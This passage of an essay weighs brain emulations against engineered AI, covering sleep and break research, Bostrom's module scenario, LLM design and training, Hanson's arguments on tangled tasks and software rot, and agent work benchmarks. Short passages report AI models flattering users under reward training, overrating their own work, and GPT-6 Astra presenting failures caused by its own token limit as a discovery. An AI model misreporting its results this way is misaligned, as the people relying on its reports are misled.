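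The orexin trials are good evidence that tweaks in general can work, since changing the activity of one receptor had a large effect on a complicated brain. They are weaker evidence that anyone could remove the need for sleep, because a tweak that removed sleepiness might leave an emulation making more and more mistakes without feeling tired.

*The new science of sleep* explains that the DEC2 mutation increases orexin, which could account for carriers' long waking days. But a stronger drive to stay awake should increase the need for recovery afterwards, and carriers seem to need less. One possible explanation is that each hour of their sleep accomplishes more. In a pair of twins, only one was a short sleeper, and that twin had stronger slow brain waves in deep sleep. A builder could easily copy the extra orexin, but making sleep more efficient would probably require knowing what slow waves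 do.

### Whether breaks and wandering thoughts are useful

Even if owners could remove a trait, doing so might reduce output. But Alexander expects competition to eliminate sexual desire almost as soon as emulations arrive, and then leisure and wandering thoughts. He sees almost no interesting difference between the resulting world and an economy of machines trading for no human purpose.

Hanson answers that Alexander underestimates what these traits do. They arose because they helped our ancestors compete, so he expects owners to repair and repurpose them instead of removing them. He says breaks raise productivity however motivated a worker is. Wandering thoughts interrupt the immediate task but help people notice hidden problems and opportunities, while love and sex help them form and keep relationships. Alexander himself works full time as a psychiatrist and also writes long, careful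 essays, and Hanson doubts that drugs to suppress sexual thoughts and daydreams would make him much more productive.

The evidence on short breaks is weaker than Hanson suggests. *Give me a break!* (Albulescu et al., 2022) combined experiments on breaks of up to ten minutes, with 2,335 people in total. People who had taken a break felt more vigorous and less tired, both by about a third of a standard deviation. They performed only 0.16 standard deviations better, a difference that could have been chance. At that size, the average person who took a break would outperform about 56 per cent of those who did not.

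Breaks also take time, so someone who rests for ten minutes after each hour of work must get 17 per cent more done in that hour to break even. Albulescu and colleagues found that breaks significantly improved performance only on less demanding tasks. But longer breaks helped more, and they suggest that people may need over ten minutes to recover from very demanding work, so Hanson could still be right about long breaks. Where a fresh copy can take over, though, the employer gets the benefit of the rest without losing working time.

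Research on mind wandering is also inconclusive. Du, Gordon and Tolmie (2025), in *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation*, asked 85 people to think of unusual uses for objects such as a brick, and to solve puzzles by finding one word that combines with each of three others. Between attempts, participants spent about 15 minutes on an easy task, and the researchers interrupted them to ask whether their minds had wandered. Mind wandering had no significant effect on the number or originality of uses. On the word puzzles, people who knew their minds were wandering did better at easy problems they had already seen, while people who didn't notice their minds wandering did worse on new problems of moderate difficulty.

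An influential experiment found that people thought of more creative uses for objects after an easy task that let their minds wander. Du and colleagues list several later experiments that did not find this benefit, though two others linked mind wandering to success on problems with a single answer. *Balancing spontaneous and controlled thought*, published in October 2026, still describes the evidence as mixed.

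These experiments don't quite test Hanson's claim. He has in mind an engineer who is writing a report and suddenly realises that a different part of the project will fail. Fifteen minutes of daydreaming about bricks is a poor model of that. Perhaps only some workers need to daydream. The emulation that stays with a project from day to day could keep its wandering mind, while the short-lived copies are tweaked to stay on task.

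Hanson's argument about relationships is less convincing when applied to output. He observes that workers who concentrate on their tasks often lose out to colleagues who are better at office politics. That gives each worker a reason to be good at politics, but an employer might get more done if nobody engaged in it. Similarly, a trait that helped our ancestors compete with one another for mates or status would not necessarily make a team of emulations more productive.

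### An edited emulation or a different machine

Some critics on internet forums accept that owners could edit emulations and conclude that an economy of emulations would not last. They argue that an employer would have no reason to keep an accountant who types numbers into a spreadsheet with virtual fingers. The employer would instead connect the mind directly to the software, give it perfect records of every conversation, and remove its hunger, sleep and need for pay. In their view, an unedited emulation keeps its evolutionary constraints, while one edited enough to lose them becomes a brain-inspired machine rather than an emulation.

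Others in the same discussion replied that better memories and new ways to communicate would not make people very inhuman. They compared these changes to the pencil, the telephone and coffee.

Part of this dispute is only about whether to call an edited copy an emulation. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition, an emulation must follow the same internal rule as the original brain, so a permanent 1 per cent increase in its sensitivity to orexin would disqualify it. By ordinary standards, the edited copy would be the same person with slightly more energy, just as someone on a daily antidepressant is still the same person. An employer would care little about the name, but it might matter to a judge deciding whether an edited copy still had the scanned person's rights.

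Premise 3 would fail in practice if a few small edits could recover most of the lost output. Evidence from living brains suggests that the amount they could recover varies by constraint. Drugs already change sleepiness, sexual desire and persistence, though increased persistence seems to have drawbacks. It is doubtful that small edits could remove the need for sleep. No known drug or mutation lets a person hold ten unrelated items in mind or follow two deliberate trains of thought at once.

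The dilemma is strongest for these last two limits. Anyone who understood the brain well enough to give it a much larger working memory could use the same knowledge to build a mind without scanning anybody. Redesigned emulations would then compete with engineered AI based on the same discoveries. A scanned brain might still be a useful starting point, since modifying a working program is often easier than writing a new one, but it would have lost the advantage of being the only mind that people could make without understanding it.

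### Minds broken into modules

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how far this process might go. People upload their minds and make many copies. Neuroscientists gradually learn to isolate parts of a mind, called modules, and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, so standards spread. An emulation then has less reason to do everything itself. It can rent an arithmetic module for its accounts, a language module to put its thoughts into words, and even an "executive" module to examine its goals and manage its affairs.

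Some emulations might prefer to keep their abilities, but Bostrom compares them to people who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans. They would enjoy the work but do it less efficiently than specialists, so emulations that outsourced it would gradually outcompete them. Eventually there might be no economic role left for human-like minds. Bostrom fears that such a world could be rich and technically advanced but contain no conscious beings.

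In a milder version, the workers stay conscious but spend all their time on repetitive drudgery, because humour, friendship and play no longer help anyone compete. Bostrom described both outcomes to weaken confidence that evolution would keep producing things people value, and did not predict either.

Bostrom also allowed that modules might work best in bundles about the size of a human mind. A mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit the executive module, in which case standard modules would hardly work at all. But he saw no compelling reason to be confident of this. Human minds may be the best arrangement only for brains made of living cells, which can't copy their parts or send large amounts of data directly to another brain.

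If Smigrodzki is right that the brain divides cleanly into parts, it would be easier to take apart as well as to improve, which would make Bostrom's scenario easier to bring about. Whole emulations would keep their evolutionary constraints for longer if Hanson is right that the parts are thoroughly entangled, but they would also be harder to replace piece by piece. An employer who could buy modules separately would have no reason to buy all of them from scanned brains. A language module taken from a person, for example, would have to compete with engineered AI that already writes and translates.

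## How free the design of engineered AI is

Premise 4 of the case against emulated labour is that engineered AI is free of evolutionary constraints. Its makers do not scan a brain, so it cannot inherit a need for sleep or a memory limited by the size of a skull. But most current systems learn from text that people wrote, and their developers do not decide in advance how the finished system will reason. These systems could therefore still acquire human weaknesses.

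### What builders can choose

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) gives an older version of the premise. Many of the advantages it lists, such as copying and faster hardware, would also apply to emulations. The main difference is that an AI's makers can use any algorithm that works, while an emulation has to reproduce one that evolved to suit living cells. The makers could also keep the AI easy to understand and modify, and they would have no reason to build in boredom.

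The freedom to change algorithms can bring large gains. Sotala cites a production-planning problem on which computers improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware contributed a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of roughly 43,000. The owner of an emulation would gain from better hardware but would have to keep running the brain's algorithm. But production planning is a favourable case, because the goal is exact and mathematicians can look for shortcuts. Nobody knows how much a better algorithm could speed up work with less exact goals, such as legal advice.

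Builders now routinely make many of these choices, such as how large a network should be. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists models with 26 billion to 397 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what a network does. Builders also choose how much of the network works at once. A "mixture of experts" network has many separate parts and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. One model on the list, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 180 billion parameters but uses about 6 billion at a time. The owner of an emulation can't choose to run only a thirtieth of the brain at a time, because the scan fixes which cells there are and how they affect one another.

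Builders can also adjust a model's memory. A model's context window is the amount of text it can process at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models in *You don't need long context* (2026) have windows of 200,000 to 1 million tokens (1 million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words). This is not directly comparable with the four or so items that a person can keep in mind, since a model may still fail to detect a contradiction between two distant passages. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) redesigns attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones, so that very long texts take less computation to process.

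Builders can even choose how precisely the computer stores each number. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a paper from the chip maker Nvidia, describes training a model of 12 billion parameters mostly in a format with only four bits per number. Before scaling, a number in this format can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. Each block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor that multiplies them all. Nvidia trained the model on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with one trained in the usual 8-bit format. On MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult exam questions, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 per cent and the 8-bit model 62.62. The 4-bit model was slightly worse at writing code, scoring 56.67 against 59.52. Nvidia's newer chips do 4-bit arithmetic two to three times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic, and the numbers take up about half the memory.

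Training failed when Nvidia used four-bit precision in every layer, so the final version kept about 16 per cent of the main layers at higher precision. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares several four-bit training methods on medium-sized models, but leaves open whether its results hold for larger production runs.

An emulation's owner could also round numbers, but the errors would have to stay smaller than the brain's own noise for the copy to meet Sandberg and Bostrom's standard. Nvidia's model only had to score well, since it had no original to match, and training could adjust its other parameters to make up for the rounding.

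Builders have similar freedom in choosing training data. A person reading without a break at an average adult's speed would need about 60,000 years to read 10 trillion tokens. An emulation running a thousand times faster would need about 60 years, and it would forget most of what it read.

Engineered AI and emulations can both share one round of training among many copies. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* points out that developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. What differs is how much the owner can buy with extra training. Epoch AI models output as proportional to

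I × Tᶜ

where I is the compute that runs the copies, T is the compute that trained the model, and c is probably around 1, though very uncertain. If c is exactly 1, ten times as much training lets a builder get the same output with a tenth of the running compute, for example by training a smaller model for longer. Doubling both kinds of compute then quadruples output. The trade-off usually works only over a few factors of ten. Still, an emulation's owner has nothing like it. More education may make an emulated lawyer better at law, but the brain that the computer has to simulate stays the same size.

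### How training fixes behaviour

Belkin, whose case against emulations is based on their legacy code, concedes that nobody has learned to engineer intelligence from first principles. Developers instead found they could grow it from large amounts of data and computation, using crude methods and little theory.

For a language model, the process begins with a network whose parameters are random numbers. A program feeds it a passage of text, and the network gives a probability to every token that might come next. The program then compares this guess with the real next token. If the network gave that token a probability p, its error, or "loss", is

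L = −ln p

A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Next, the program works out how the loss would change if each parameter were slightly larger, and moves every parameter a tiny distance in the direction that reduces the loss:

new w = w − η × dL/dw

Here w is one parameter and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens.

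No one tells the network what a noun is or how to add. If an internal arrangement helps predict the text, training tends to strengthen it, whether or not a person would have thought of it. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, contrasts this with the symbolic AI that dominated research from the 1960s to the mid-1980s. Its programmers wrote facts and decision rules that imitated how people would approach a problem. They could read the rules their systems followed, which developers of neural networks cannot do, but neural networks turned out to be far more capable.

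Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, or reward it for answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic test. This changes what counts as success but still doesn't specify how the network should achieve it. A model rewarded for pleasing answers may become more accurate or more flattering.

Training resembles natural selection, except that developers choose the standard of success. If they dislike the result, they can change the data or the reward and train again. But they still choose a target and see what reaches it, so Belkin is right to prefer the word "grown".

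### Human habits learned from text

The training method gives a direct reason to expect human mistakes. Suppose that 70 per cent of the answers to a certain trick question in the training text are wrong in the same way, and the rest are right. If the network gives the wrong answer a probability q, its average loss on that question is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

which is lowest when q is 0.7. The best predictor of human writing therefore makes this mistake as often as people do. Sotala expected that an AI "might never have the biases in the first place", which was reasonable for a system that programmers would build out of logic and statistics. It is a poor guide to one that begins by predicting what people write.

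Experiments have found some of these habits. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) reported that models share the well-known human tendency to accept an invalid argument more often when its conclusion is believable. For example, "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid even though its conclusion is true.

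In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues published a more ambitious project in *Nature*, a model called Centaur that was meant to reproduce human choices in general. They further trained one of Meta's Llama language models on records of 160 psychology experiments, which contained over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. In nearly all the experiments, Centaur was better than psychologists' specialised models at predicting the choices of participants who were not in its training data.

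Centaur shows that a network can learn human patterns of choice when trained to, but it does not show that every language model has them. Some psychologists also doubt that Centaur works at all like a mind. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to pick a particular option, and on some of those tasks Centaur still predicted well what people had chosen under the original instructions. It may therefore have learned regularities in the answers without using the instructions as a person would. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, in which people usually manage about seven.

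Bowers's result counts against Centaur as a theory of the mind, but an employer might welcome a network that learned to reproduce human choices without the human memory limit. Similarly, a chatbot may write that it is tired, because people often do, but its parameters are the same at the millionth request as at the first. Training on text can teach a network what people say and how they judge without reproducing the glutamate in their prefrontal cortex.

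Training can also produce weaknesses that people do not have. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 on a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. The model decoded messages correctly 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13 per cent when it was unlikely. The rule is the same in both cases, and a patient person could apply it to either. McCoy's team later found that o1, a model trained to reason step by step, did much better but still had more trouble with unlikely answers. Both models are now old, and their successors make fewer such errors. The pattern is still a clear case of a handicap that comes from how developers made a system rather than from evolution.

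Hooker describes another one, "catastrophic forgetting". When developers train a network on new material, it often gets worse at what it could already do, because the new training overwrites parameters that its old skills relied on. People keep old skills much better. A firm that wants its AI to learn from each day's work must retrain it carefully, or keep notes and put them in the context window. An emulation would go on learning as an employee does, but it would need sleep.

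### Designs that suit the chips

Builders are free to choose a design only if they have the hardware to run it. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. This problem held back neural networks for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the huge numbers of matrix multiplications the networks need. Progress came when researchers in the 2000s turned to graphics chips, developed for video games and animation. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

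When Hooker wrote, a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, so manufacturers prefer to design for AI models that already make money. Ideas that need a different kind of calculation run poorly on those chips and look worse than they are. Capsule networks, for example, were an attempt to fix known faults in image recognition, such as trouble with rotated objects. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for matrix multiplication. They may not have been a better idea, but the available chips made that hard to test.

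*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about the Transformer, the design behind most language models. Chips optimised for Transformers could discourage work on text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage in several steps instead of writing one token after another. The builders of *DeepSeek-V4* changed a good deal but kept the Transformer, which dates from 2017, and reused other parts of their previous model with only minor adjustments.

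Other builders have made larger design changes. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a model that combines attention with recurrent layers, which read text in order and keep a running summary of it. Nvidia's 4-bit model used a similar combination. It is hard to tell how much such designs help, because the open models available for comparison were trained on different data and different amounts of it.

A design may also suit one company's chips and not another's. DeepSeek-V4-Flash stores most of its parameters in four bits each. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running the model on older AMD chips that have no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. These chips have to unpack the parameters during computation, which reduces the benefit of storing them in so few bits.

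AI researchers who work with existing chips are a little like Jacob's tinkerer, although a company with enough money can order a new chip. Emulations would face the same constraint. They would run in data centres on chips that engineers had designed for other software, and a brain's irregular connections might suit those chips as badly as capsule networks did. Someone could build chips that imitate neurons, but Hooker lists these among the research directions that struggle to find funding because they have no immediate commercial use.

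### Birds and aircraft

Engineers have often outdone biology without copying it. Alexander's examples at Slate Star Codex are cars, planes and power plants. Power plants burn coal or split uranium instead of imitating how cells get energy from food. These examples show that copying is unnecessary, but we can't infer from them how much better a free design will be. Language models also fit the pattern less well than cars do, because they are trained on text that humans wrote.

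Flight allows a more exact comparison because people have measured how much energy both birds and aircraft use. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) estimates how far each can carry a kilogram of its own weight on one joule.

| Flyer | Designer | Kilogram-metres per joule | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | Evolution | 2.2 | 1.4 to 3.0 |
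| Boeing 747-400 | Engineers | 0.61 | 0.39 to 0.83 |
| Gossamer Albatross, a human-powered aircraft | Engineers | 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.46 |
| Monarch butterfly | Evolution | 0.21 | 0.065 to 0.36 |
| Wright Flyer | Engineers | 0.042 | 0.022 to 0.061 |

On these figures, the albatross is 1.7 to 7.7 times as efficient as the 747. *Flights of wonder*, a post announcing the project's results, says that evolution "mostly won."

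AI Impacts later came to the opposite conclusion on this measure after adding a single aircraft, the solar-powered Airbus Zephyr S, with a score of 111.7, about 50 times the albatross's. That score is unsound because AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divides the 56,000 kilometres the plane flew in 26 days by the energy in one full battery, although the sun kept supplying more. Allowing one full charge per day reduces the score to about 4.3, and even that leaves out solar power that went straight to the motors. The albatross's score is also inflated, because it leaves out the energy the bird draws from the wind.

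Comparing shapes avoids the problem of free energy. The lift-to-drag ratio is the weight a flyer's wings hold up divided by the air resistance it must overcome. Life Itself's *Planes II*, a chapter on the physics of flight, gives a ratio of 20 for an albatross, 18 for a 747 and 12 for a common tern. *Aerodynamic efficiency of gliding birds vs comparable UAVs* (Harvey and Inman, 2021) reviews measurements of gliding birds and similar-sized drones. It finds no definitive evidence that any bird species was more or less efficient than a comparable drone, partly because different ways of measuring birds give conflicting results.

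Physics explains much of this similarity. According to *Planes II*, the distance that a bird or plane can fly without refuelling is roughly

range = engine efficiency × share of weight that is fuel × lift-to-drag ratio × 4,000 km

The last figure depends only on gravity and the energy in the fuel, and is about the same for jet fuel and goose fat. With an engine efficiency of one third, half the weight in fuel and a ratio of 20, the range is about 13,000 kilometres. The longest recorded non-stop flight by a bird, a bar-tailed godwit, was 11,000 kilometres when the chapter was written, and the record for a 747 was 16,560 kilometres.

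Aircraft engineers gained much more from choosing what the machine was for than from making it efficient. Tennekes (2009), in *The Simple Science of Flight*, calculates that a 747 burns about 3 per cent of its weight in fuel each hour, while a hummingbird consumes about 4 per cent in honey. In that hour, the 747 carries up to 400 people 560 miles. No bird could do that, however efficient it was, and a bird also has to find food and raise chicks with the same body.

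AI Impacts treats its figures as weak evidence because they cover few flyers, hardly any of which evolved or were designed to do well on these measures alone. The figures still count against assuming that a designed system must be far more efficient than an evolved one. Where evolution has come close to a physical limit, freer design can add little efficiency. Nobody knows whether human thought is close to such a limit, because no formula gives the minimum computation needed for a task such as giving good legal advice.

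### How much of the premise holds

In *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, Hanson doubts that design freedom would decide whether software from human brains loses to other software once both run on the same hardware. People had told him that other software would win because it could have fewer biases and more reliable memory, and be easier to understand and modify. He replied that familiar software seems to have the same handicaps. In informal polls of his Twitter followers in 2017, only a quarter expected human-like software to lose badly to the kinds of software then in use. Most who expected it to lose thought entirely new kinds would beat it, but Hanson objected that these would start with less investment.

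The enormous investment in large language models has resolved part of that objection. These models are also hard to understand and share some human biases, as Hanson would have predicted. But his reply does not work for every constraint, since a language model with a million-token window is not limited to a person's working memory and does not tire.

Premise 4 is therefore true of constraints that come from anatomy and body chemistry, including sleep, fatigue and the four-item limit, but not of habits of judgement, which engineered AI can learn from human text. Developers can reduce those habits by changing the data or rewarding correct answers, and have far more room to do so than the owner of an emulation, who can only teach it, tweak it or scan someone else. Developers also have to deal with faults they introduce themselves, such as forgetting. Since engineered AI and emulations would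 both have weaknesses, the better choice for an employer could vary from job to job.

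## Whether evolved minds do interdependent work better

Hanson expects emulations to do best at work that requires close coordination with a lot of other work. He grants that the human mind evolved to suit foragers and runs on hardware that communicates poorly with anything outside the brain. But he thinks evolution connected the parts of the mind better than programmers connect the parts of their software, and that this matters most in management and similar jobs. Hanson developed the argument in blog posts from about 2016, when people still wrote most software by hand, and AI systems that learn from data are a harder test for it.

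### Which tasks are interdependent

In *A Tangled Task Future*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson treats two tasks as interdependent when people must coordinate them carefully and in detail. He calls a task "tangled" if it belongs to a part of the economy with many such dependencies. Dependencies on the physical world also count, so a task that one person does alone can be tangled.

A manager who brings a product launch forward by a month has to change the advertising, the hiring plan and the supplier orders, and each change affects other people's plans. A bottling machine operator can work well knowing little beyond the machine, the bottles and the shift's target. Hanson distinguishes more interdependent work, such as planning, developing strategy, judging quality, thinking creatively, interpreting, communicating, selling and advising, from less interdependent work, such as monitoring, moving objects,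 operating and repairing machines, using computers and drafting designs. He says that interdependent work tends to pay better and that the most interdependent work clusters in the centres of the largest cities.

A task can be complicated but have few links to other work. Designing an engagement ring takes skill, but a designer with a clear brief can finish it without consulting anyone.

Hanson compares automation to untangling a pile of cables, where people start with the loosest one. A firm that automates a task has to pay for the software and adapt the neighbouring tasks. Both costs are low for a simple task with few neighbours, so firms automate such tasks first. He expects the weaknesses of software to matter more as firms move on to the interdependent tasks that remain.

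### Why a brain might be better connected

The brain's supposed advantage comes from a shortage of space. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson contrasts evolution with a programmer, who can write each new function in an empty file because computer memory is cheap. A new brain circuit needed room in the skull and food to run it. Evolution could enlarge the brain, drop an old circuit, or find a way to do the same things with less space and energy. Hanson thinks this pressure, over a very long time, produced general-purpose circuits that many abilities share.

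Programmers usually manage complexity by making a program modular, which means dividing it into parts with few links between them. If a program has 20 parts and each affects all the others, there are 190 links. If the programmer sorts the parts into four groups of five, where the parts within a group still affect one another but only one link joins each pair of groups, there are 46. A change inside one group then rarely disturbs the rest. But the groups may duplicate one another's work, and none can easily draw on everything the program contains.

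Hanson also believes that software decays as people adapt it. Each change adds links that the original design did not allow for, so later changes cause more trouble. Suppose that every change forces an average of m further changes elsewhere. A single intended change then leads to a total of

1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

changes. That is 2 when m is 0.5 and 10 when m is 0.9. As m approaches 1 the repairs become endless, and it is cheaper to write a new program. Hanson thinks this is why most software in use is a replacement for the first program that did the job, not an edited version of it. People also become less flexible as they learn, but he sees little sign of decay in the older, evolved parts of the brain that do the learning.

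He expects an organisation to use both kinds of mind. Each step of deliberate thought uses a person's whole brain, which is wasteful for simple work, so ordinary software should handle the details. Brains should handle decisions that depend on a wide range of slowly changing considerations.

The evidence that brains are unusually well connected is indirect. Hanson relies mainly on how flexibly people behave and how often brains keep working after local damage. As his exchange with Smigrodzki showed, nobody knows how cleanly the brain divides into parts.

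### Old systems that cost too much to replace

Belkin used the term "legacy code" to explain why emulations would lose. Hanson points out that legacy code often survives. A bank may keep a program for decades because hundreds of other systems depend on it, even though nobody would design it the same way today. Human minds are similar, because people have built language, contract law, firms and most tools around them. A worker with a very different kind of mind might do a job better and still cost more if everyone around it had to change how they worked.

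In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asks why some old technologies almost disappear while others last. Asphalt carries far more traffic than gravel, but builders still use plenty of wood alongside steel. He argues that an old technology survives when the advantage of the new one varies a lot between uses. Suppose that this advantage averages μ, with a standard deviation of σ, and follows a bell curve. The share of uses in which the old technology is still better is then

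Φ(−μ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If μ equals σ, the old technology keeps 16 per cent of uses. If μ is twice σ, it keeps about 2 per cent, and at three times σ it keeps about 0.1 per cent. Mental work is extremely varied, so Hanson expects emulations to keep some of it for a long time. But nobody has measured either quantity, and μ increases whenever engineered AI improves.

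In *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, Hanson replies that familiar software shares the faults people find in brain software. This reply adds less to his case, because a fault that emulations and engineered AI share gives neither an advantage.

One reader replied that most employers would want only part of a human mind. A helpline worker could do without concern for status, and a mind that sorts satellite photographs could do without speech. If the parts of the mind are as closely connected as Hanson believes, the unneeded ones would be hard to remove. The close connections that would make an emulation good at broad jobs would therefore also make it expensive to use for narrow ones.

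### Whether trained networks decay

The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disputed the claim that software decays. He pointed out that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, was written for one type of 1990s PC but now runs much of the internet and is the basis of the kernel in Android phones. The Apache web server is so heavily patched that its name is a pun on "a patchy server".

Hanson replied in *Why Does Software Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, by separating a system's architecture from its content. Content is whatever people can add or change without disturbing the rest, and architecture is everything else. A program can grow for decades if its architecture suits a stable problem. When the problem changes enough to need a different architecture, programmers mostly have to start again. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because anyone can explain a program's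 long life by saying that its architecture fit the problem. In *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), a podcast interview, Hanson still argued that large programs inevitably decay.

A reader raised a more serious objection in the comments on Overcoming Bias. Gradually turning one hand-written program into another is hard because most intermediate versions do not work. A neural network's behaviour changes smoothly with its parameters, so training can adapt it to a new task in small steps and reuse much of what it has learned. The reader also attributed mental decline in old age to ageing cells rather than a lifetime of adaptation, since muscles and livers decline too. Hanson answered that networks still have some architecture, though less than programs. He added that networks had not yet dealt with the complex systems he had in mind, and he doubted that they would do better.

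Neural networks have now dealt with many more complex systems. A single language model can write software, translate and draft reports, and its developers adapt it by training it further. This supports the reader's view. In support of Hanson's view, networks can forget old skills when they learn new ones, and developers still start some new models from random parameters. But a developer may start again to get a larger network or a better design, so starting again is weak evidence of decay.

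Hanson's own explanation of the brain, that a shortage of space forced evolution to build circuits that many abilities share, also suggests that trained networks should be well connected. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model was trained on 10 trillion tokens, or more than 800 per parameter. It had far too little room to memorise them all, so training had to find patterns that would serve many purposes. Evolution had much longer to search, but training can make its adjustments in seconds instead of generations.

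### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them for clients on freelance platforms. An AI agent is a model that can use a computer and work through many steps without help. The projects include animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. Half of them took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours. The agent receives the client's written brief and the files the professional had, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. It succeeds if its work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it.

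In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the test's 240 projects. The following January, Jason Hausenloy, one of the test's creators, told The Washington Post (2026) that AI models were "not close" to automating real jobs. By July, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

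Some of the improvement came from a better setup for the agents. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its work as a demanding client would. The critic helped because agents tended to overrate their own work. An employer could provide the same setup, so the higher scores are a better guide to what AI can do at work.

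These results are better evidence about skill than about interdependence. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required interaction with other people, physical work, or work whose results take time to appear. Every remaining project came with a written brief and all the necessary files. Many of the projects are difficult, but like the engagement ring project, they have few links to other work. In February 2026, Epoch AI criticized economic benchmarks in general for using tasks that are too self-contained to indicate full automation.

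The same limitation applies to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers 122 long professional tasks from 55 branches of industry. The best agent, using Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9 per cent of them. Each task has a verifiable outcome, unlike many of a manager's decisions.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI ran a test closer to real work, using tasks that its own staff do. In the first round, six models each attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model got roughly the background information that a new employee would, plus a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

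Epoch's researchers then graded the results by hand against the requirements they would set for an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 per cent of the requirements. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result. The models were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement.

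GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that is an example of poor judgement. It had to run a small experiment on other AI models, and it allowed them so few tokens that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. A careful researcher would have asked whether the experiment's design had caused the failures, which requires connecting them to the token limit chosen much earlier.

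*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. None met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although they score almost the same on Epoch's index of general benchmarks. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

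A high average can hide how rarely a model finishes a whole task. Suppose that a task has ten requirements and that a model meets each one independently with probability r. It meets all ten with probability

r¹⁰

which is 1 per cent when r is 0.65, 14 per cent when r is 0.82, and 90 per cent when r is 0.99. Real mistakes often occur together, so these figures are only illustrative. They suggest that a model could improve steadily for a long time while its employer still had to check everything, and then become able to work alone quite quickly. Epoch has already seen this happen once. It dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and its staff now partly automate that step.

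### Software written by AI

AI has gone furthest in software, where it writes most of the code at some companies. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the code its staff contributed in September, a figure also reported in *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta* (Linford, 2026). The company's engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. *OpenAI's research starts compounding on itself* (Linford, 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agents do 3.1 workdays for every workday by a human.

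Neither number measures how much of the job AI has taken over. If an engineer spends a morning deciding what a program should do and Claude then writes all of it, Claude's share of the code is 100 per cent. Agents can also log many workdays on attempts that people discard. But the figures show that people no longer need to write most of the code, although Hanson thought programming would long depend on the close connections in human minds.

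The division of labour resembles the one Hanson predicted, with people responsible for the overall plan and software for the details. But engineers may keep the final decision for other reasons, such as because the company holds them responsible for it or because they were already in charge when the AI arrived.

Hanson also predicted that programs written by other programs would be badly organised and would decay faster than hand-written ones. A reader confirmed this for simple tools that generate code from a database's structure. Hanson expected it because the program doing the writing would itself be modular and poorly connected, which may not be true of a language model. The test will be whether engineers can still adapt Claude's code in five or ten years. Even if they can't, decay would do less harm than it used to, because an AI that writes code easily can also replace it easily.

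### How well Hanson's prediction has held up

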